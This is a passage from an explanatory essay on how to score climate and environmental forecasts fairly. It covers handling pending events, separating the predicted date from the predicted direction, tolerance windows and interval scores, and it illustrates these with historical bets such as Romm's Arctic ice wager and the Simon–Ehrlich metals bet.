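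Penny won the first comparison because the products that had already failed were the ones that failed early. Judging climate forecasters only on events that have already happened would likewise favor those who lean toward early dates, while using only events that have not happened, as the lists of expired warnings do, favors those who name late dates or none. Leaving out pending cases can also discard most of the evidence. In the bureau's flood forecasts, the river stayed below even the minor flood level for all seven days of the forecast more than 81 percent of the time.

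The choice of cutoff can also change which forecaster scores better. "Omar" had as much information as Hannah but predicted failures too late, while "Muli" knew less but made no systematic error. Omar beat Muli with a six-month cutoff and narrowly lost with a twelve-month one. Both results are correct, because Omar was better over the shorter period and Muli over the longer one. But someone who chooses the cutoff after seeing the results can choose the winner, so people comparing forecasters should fix it beforehand.

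Taggart and colleagues use the same cutoff for every forecast. But forecasts of environmental harm were made in different years, so some have had fifty years to come true and others five. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends the approach to follow-up periods of different lengths, and gives versions of the Brier score and the CRPS for them.

Many forecasters give one date instead of a distribution, and how to score it depends on what the date means. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Taggart and colleagues show that people can score medians fairly while the event is pending. They replace any date later than today, including the event's unknown date, with today's date, and then measure the gap between the forecast and the event. In 2026, a median of 2016 for an ice-free Arctic has an error of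 ten years so far, while a median of 2035 has no error yet.

A forecaster's mean date can't be scored this way, because it depends on how late the latest possible dates are, and nothing observed so far can test those. Two forecasters could agree about every year up to 2026 and still have means decades apart. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never," the mean isn't finite.

### Three forecasters, two questions

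Even a proper score measures only how well a forecaster predicted the statements it is applied to. Suppose three forecasters each give probabilities to two statements about a shrinking quantity. The first is that it will not cross a certain threshold within 20 years, and the second is that it will have clearly declined by year 20. Both statements come true.

| | No event within 20 years | Clear decline by year 20 | Log score, date | Log score, direction | Sum |
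|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 99% | −2.30 | −0.01 | −2.31 |
| B | 70% | 95% | −0.36 | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| C | 99% | 10% | −0.01 | −2.30 | −2.31 |

C scores best on the date alone, because C correctly predicted that the threshold would not be crossed for 20 years, but C's reason was a mistaken denial of the trend. A scores best on the direction alone, despite being 90 percent sure of an event that did not happen. Adding the two scores puts B well ahead, with A and C tied.

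Adding the two scores is legitimate because the sum of two proper scores is also proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note. But it assumes that the two questions matter equally. A shipping company planning a new route might care mostly about the date, while a government deciding whether there is a problem at all might care more about the direction. In this example, B stays ahead of C unless the date counts more than about six and a half times as much as the direction, and ahead of A unless the direction counts more than about 47 times as much as the date. Any change from equal weights breaks the tie between A and C.

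If nobody had chosen the questions beforehand, A's supporters would point to the decline and C's to the missing event, and each side would have an accurate score showing that its forecaster won. The date and the direction therefore need separate questions, and people need to agree on the questions and their weights before they know the outcome. A question about the rate would also help, because a forecaster could get the date and direction right while expecting ten times the decline that occurred.

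Two outcomes are still very little evidence about a forecaster's skill. An outcome with a 10 percent chance happens one time in ten, so A may have been unlucky.

### The double penalty

Weather forecasters have a related problem. When they grade a forecast day by day or place by place, predicting a storm on the wrong day or in the wrong place can score worse than predicting no storm at all. Suppose someone predicts a storm on Tuesday and it comes on Wednesday. If a storm counts as 1 and no storm as 0, the forecast is off by 1 on both days, so the squared errors add up to 2. A forecast of no storm is off by 1 only on Wednesday, for a total of 1.

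Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, explain that it can make a more detailed weather model look worse than a coarser one. The detailed model produces sharp, realistic bands of rain and is penalized twice for each one that is slightly out of place. Electricity forecasters have the same problem with household demand. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes how a forecast that puts a peak of the right size half an hour early can score worse than one with no peak.

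Asking whether something will happen *by* a date largely avoids the problem. Suppose the storm comes on day 5 and scoring stops at day 10. On the CRPS, a forecast of day 4 is wrong for one day and a forecast of "no storm" is wrong for five, from day 5 to day 10, so the near miss scores better, as it should.

A forecast that gets the date badly wrong can score worse than a forecast that the event will never happen. If the first ice-free Arctic summer came in 2050 and scoring stopped in 2060, the forecast of 2013 as the date would have a penalty of 37 years, and a forecast of "never" would have a penalty of 10. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) looked for the point where this happens in an artificial weather example by shifting a forecast increasingly far from the event. Under all the scores tested, a shift of about 15 units made the forecast roughly as bad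 as one that left the event out. There is no general limit on how late an event can be before a forecast of "never" would have scored better, because the limit depends on the score and on the forecast's spread.

One remedy is a tolerance window, which counts a forecast as a hit if the event comes close enough. Ebert (2009), in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, applied spatial windows to a Brisbane rain forecast that meteorologists had judged good, although it put the rain slightly too far east. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect, the forecast scored 0.27 for light rain and 0.15 for heavy rain. When Ebert instead compared how much of each surrounding area had rain, the forecast was useful for heavy rain at scales of 45 kilometers and above. The method measures how precisely a forecaster can place the rain, and it works for time as well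 as space.

Another remedy is to shift the forecast in time before comparing it with what happened. In *A locally time-invariant metric for climate model ensemble predictions of extreme risk*, Virdee, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) used this to test how well climate models simulate very hot days in nine cities. A climate model can't predict the weather on a particular date, so they matched each simulated day with an observed day within a set number of days of it. They used each day only once, so that five simulated hot days couldn't all be matched to the same observed one. A window of 15 days either side tended to work well, and one of 30 days did worse at predicting temperatures on the hottest days, though the differences between methods were small.

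Both remedies depend on how much error in the date the scorer allows. *An early warning indicator for atmospheric blocking events using transfer operators* (2015) counts a forecast of a stalled weather pattern as a hit only if the pattern forms within a chosen number of days of the predicted date. Skill scores rise as this tolerance widens, and if it is infinite, the date has no effect on the score.

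When someone chooses the tolerance after the date has passed, a defender can always find one that keeps the forecast open, and a critic can always insist on none. With a tolerance of three years, the Arctic forecast for 2013 failed in 2016. With 20 years it is still open until 2033, and with 50 until 2063. A generous tolerance chosen afterward also rewards vagueness, because someone who had said "some time this century" would get the same hit as someone who had named a year. One version of Ebert's method partly guards against this, because a wider window makes false alarms easier as well as hits.

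A better safeguard is to let forecasters choose their own range in advance and charge them for its width. Gneiting and Raftery proposed an interval score that does this. For a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the date, one version is

interval score = 0.1 × width of the range + years by which the event falls outside it

Suppose one forecaster gives years 10 to 16 and another gives years 0 to 60. If the event comes in year 17, the first scores 1.6 and the second scores 6. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster wins despite missing by a year. If the event comes in year 30, the first scores 14.6 and the second still scores 6, so the second wins. Forecasters get credit for being close, and nobody has to decide afterward how close is close enough.

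### Bets as agreed scores

A bet is another way to settle the scoring in advance. Both sides have to agree on the event, the data, the deadline and the exceptions, which is more than most published forecasts specify. But an even-money bet shows only which side of 50 percent each person is on, so someone who is 51 percent sure and someone who is 99 percent sure could both take the same side of it.

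In late 2007 the climate writer Joseph Romm bet that the Arctic would be essentially free of ice by the end of 2020. According to ThinkProgress' *Another big climate bet*, he would win if the ice fell below 10 percent of its average minimum for 1979–2000. That is roughly 0.7 million square kilometers, a little stricter than the usual threshold for an ice-free Arctic. Data from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center would decide the bet, which would be void if two or more volcanic eruptions matched Pinatubo's. The climate modeler James Annan and the bloggers William Connolley and Brian Schmidt put up a total of $1,000 against him. All three accepted that the planet was warming, and Schmidt described the bet as one against "over-alarmism."

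Romm lost, since even the record low of 2012 left about 3.4 million square kilometers of ice. The bet settled that 2020 was too early. It did not settle whether the ice was declining, which both sides already believed, or whether the climate models were badly wrong, which they disagreed about. Annan thought it unreasonable to call the models badly wrong, while Romm thought they showed the ice shrinking too slowly. Romm was right about the models of the time, but he got no credit for that because the bet was on one early date.

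In 2008 Noel Keenlyside and colleagues forecast in *Nature* that natural swings would briefly offset global warming, leaving average temperatures for two overlapping ten-year periods, 2000–2010 and 2005–2015, slightly cooler than the average for 1994–2004. Both periods were already under way. On the climate research blog RealClimate, Rahmstorf, Mann and colleagues (2008) offered Keenlyside's team a bet on the direction of the change, with €2,500 on each period. They specified the temperature record that Keenlyside's team had used, proposed a neutral arbiter, and included an exception for a large volcanic eruption or meteorite. They had also checked with the forecasters, who said it was a serious forecast and not just an experiment in method.

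Keenlyside's team ignored the offer, but anyone can still score the forecast using the published terms. According to RealClimate's *And the winner is* (2015), no cooling occurred, and temperatures ran more than 0.15°C above the forecast. The forecast got the direction wrong for its period, and a delay can't explain the miss, because the temporary dip it predicted had to come in those years or not at all. One of the forecasters, Mojib Latif, had said in 2010 that people should not attach too much significance to a few years, and that if the forecast was wrong by 2015, "I will be the last one to deny it." In 2015 he called the forecast an experimental product whose main purpose had been to shake up the scientific community.

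Keenlyside's team also expected the planet to keep warming in the long run, so the outcome did not test that. The first half of the bet was also a weaker test than it looked. Seven and a half of its ten years had already passed, and a reader calculated that the remaining months would have to be about a quarter of a degree cooler than those years for the forecasters to win. The terms, though careful, still left room for a dispute about what the forecasters meant. Another reader argued that the terms misread the forecast, because the model showed warming slowing down, not reversing. Rahmstorf replied that he and his colleagues had discussed this with the forecasters before proposing the bet.

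The most famous environmental bet was about prices. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, who had forecast mass famine, accepted with two colleagues, one of them John Holdren. They chose $200 worth of each of five metals, which were chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower they would pay him. All five metals fell in price when adjusted for inflation, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

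Ehrlich was wrong about the direction of five metal prices over one decade. The world added about 800 million people in those ten years, so the result refuted the idea that a growing population must quickly make metals more expensive. But it was weak evidence about famine or the environment, because metal prices also depend on recessions, new mines and substitutes. Luck also played a part. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900.

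In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed another bet, on 15 trends that included global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon declined because most of the trends did not directly measure human welfare. Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on physical changes and Simon on their consequences for people, so they could have disagreed for decades while each was right about his own question.

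Bets are also supposed to show who is sincere. RealClimate's *Don't climate bet against the house* (2021) cites Richard Lindzen, a prominent skeptic of climate alarm, who would bet on cooling only at odds so extreme that they put him "well inside the mainstream." But a bet is weak evidence of sincerity if the loser doesn't pay. Annan won $10,000 from two Russian scientists who had bet against warming, but they stopped answering his emails. Romm had not paid either as of February 2021. Holding the stakes in escrow would fix this. Publishing a probability and scoring it with a proper scoring rule requires no stake, and it also shows how confident the forecaster was.

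### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster who wants credit for the direction even if the date turns out wrong can arrange for it in advance.

1. **Publish a distribution over dates.** For an ice-free September in the Arctic, it might be 3 percent by 2030, 25 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2075, leaving 20 percent for later or never. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Define the event as carefully as the bettors did, with a threshold, a data set, and a choice between the first ice-free day and the first ice-free month.

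2. **Name the conditions.** If the forecast assumes a path of emissions or no large eruption, write that down, along with how to score the forecast if the assumption fails. For warming, implied TCR does this by measuring the warming against the forcing that occurred. Give a probability for the condition as well if you want people to treat the result as a prediction.

3. **Add nearer checkpoints.** Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 properly until decades from now, and even then it is a single outcome. A forecaster could also give an 85 percent chance that average September ice in 2031–2035 will be below the average for 2021–2025. Averages over several years are better than single years, which mostly reflect the weather. Checkpoints for the same quantity tend to succeed or fail together, so five of them are not five independent tests.

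4. **State what would count against the direction.** Choose a result and a year, and say how much it would lower your confidence. If the ice in 2031–2035 is no lower than in 2021–2025, does the chance that it is in long-term decline drop from 97 percent to 90, or to 60?

5. **Keep old dates visible when you revise.** Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but the old version should still get its score. Otherwise a forecaster who gives 90 percent to the next ten years could replace the forecast in year nine, do it again nine years later, and never record a miss. Publish the new distribution beside the old one with the reason for the change, and score both.

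None of this takes much work, and most of it fits in a short table, but a distribution of dates makes a worse headline than a single date.

In a shorter version of this method, readers first find the probability the forecaster gave, the exact outcome it applied to, and the deadline. They then check whether the forecast's stated condition held. Finally, they score the date, and separately score the direction against what people who disagreed with the forecaster expected at the time.

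In his bet, Romm put his chances of winning at 2 to 1 or better, so he gave at least 67 percent to an essentially ice-free Arctic by the end of 2020. There were no eruptions like Pinatubo's, so the bet's condition held. The Arctic didn't become essentially ice-free, which gives him a Brier score of at least 0.44, worse than the 0.25 he would have earned by saying 50 percent. His log score is −1.10 or lower. He gave no probability for the direction, and his opponents also expected less ice, so he earns no credit over them there. He also wrote that it was "very safe" to expect an essentially ice-free Arctic by 2030, but he gave no number for that forecast, which is still pending. If he meant 95 percent, his Brier score will be 0.0025 if it comes true and 0.90 if it doesn't.
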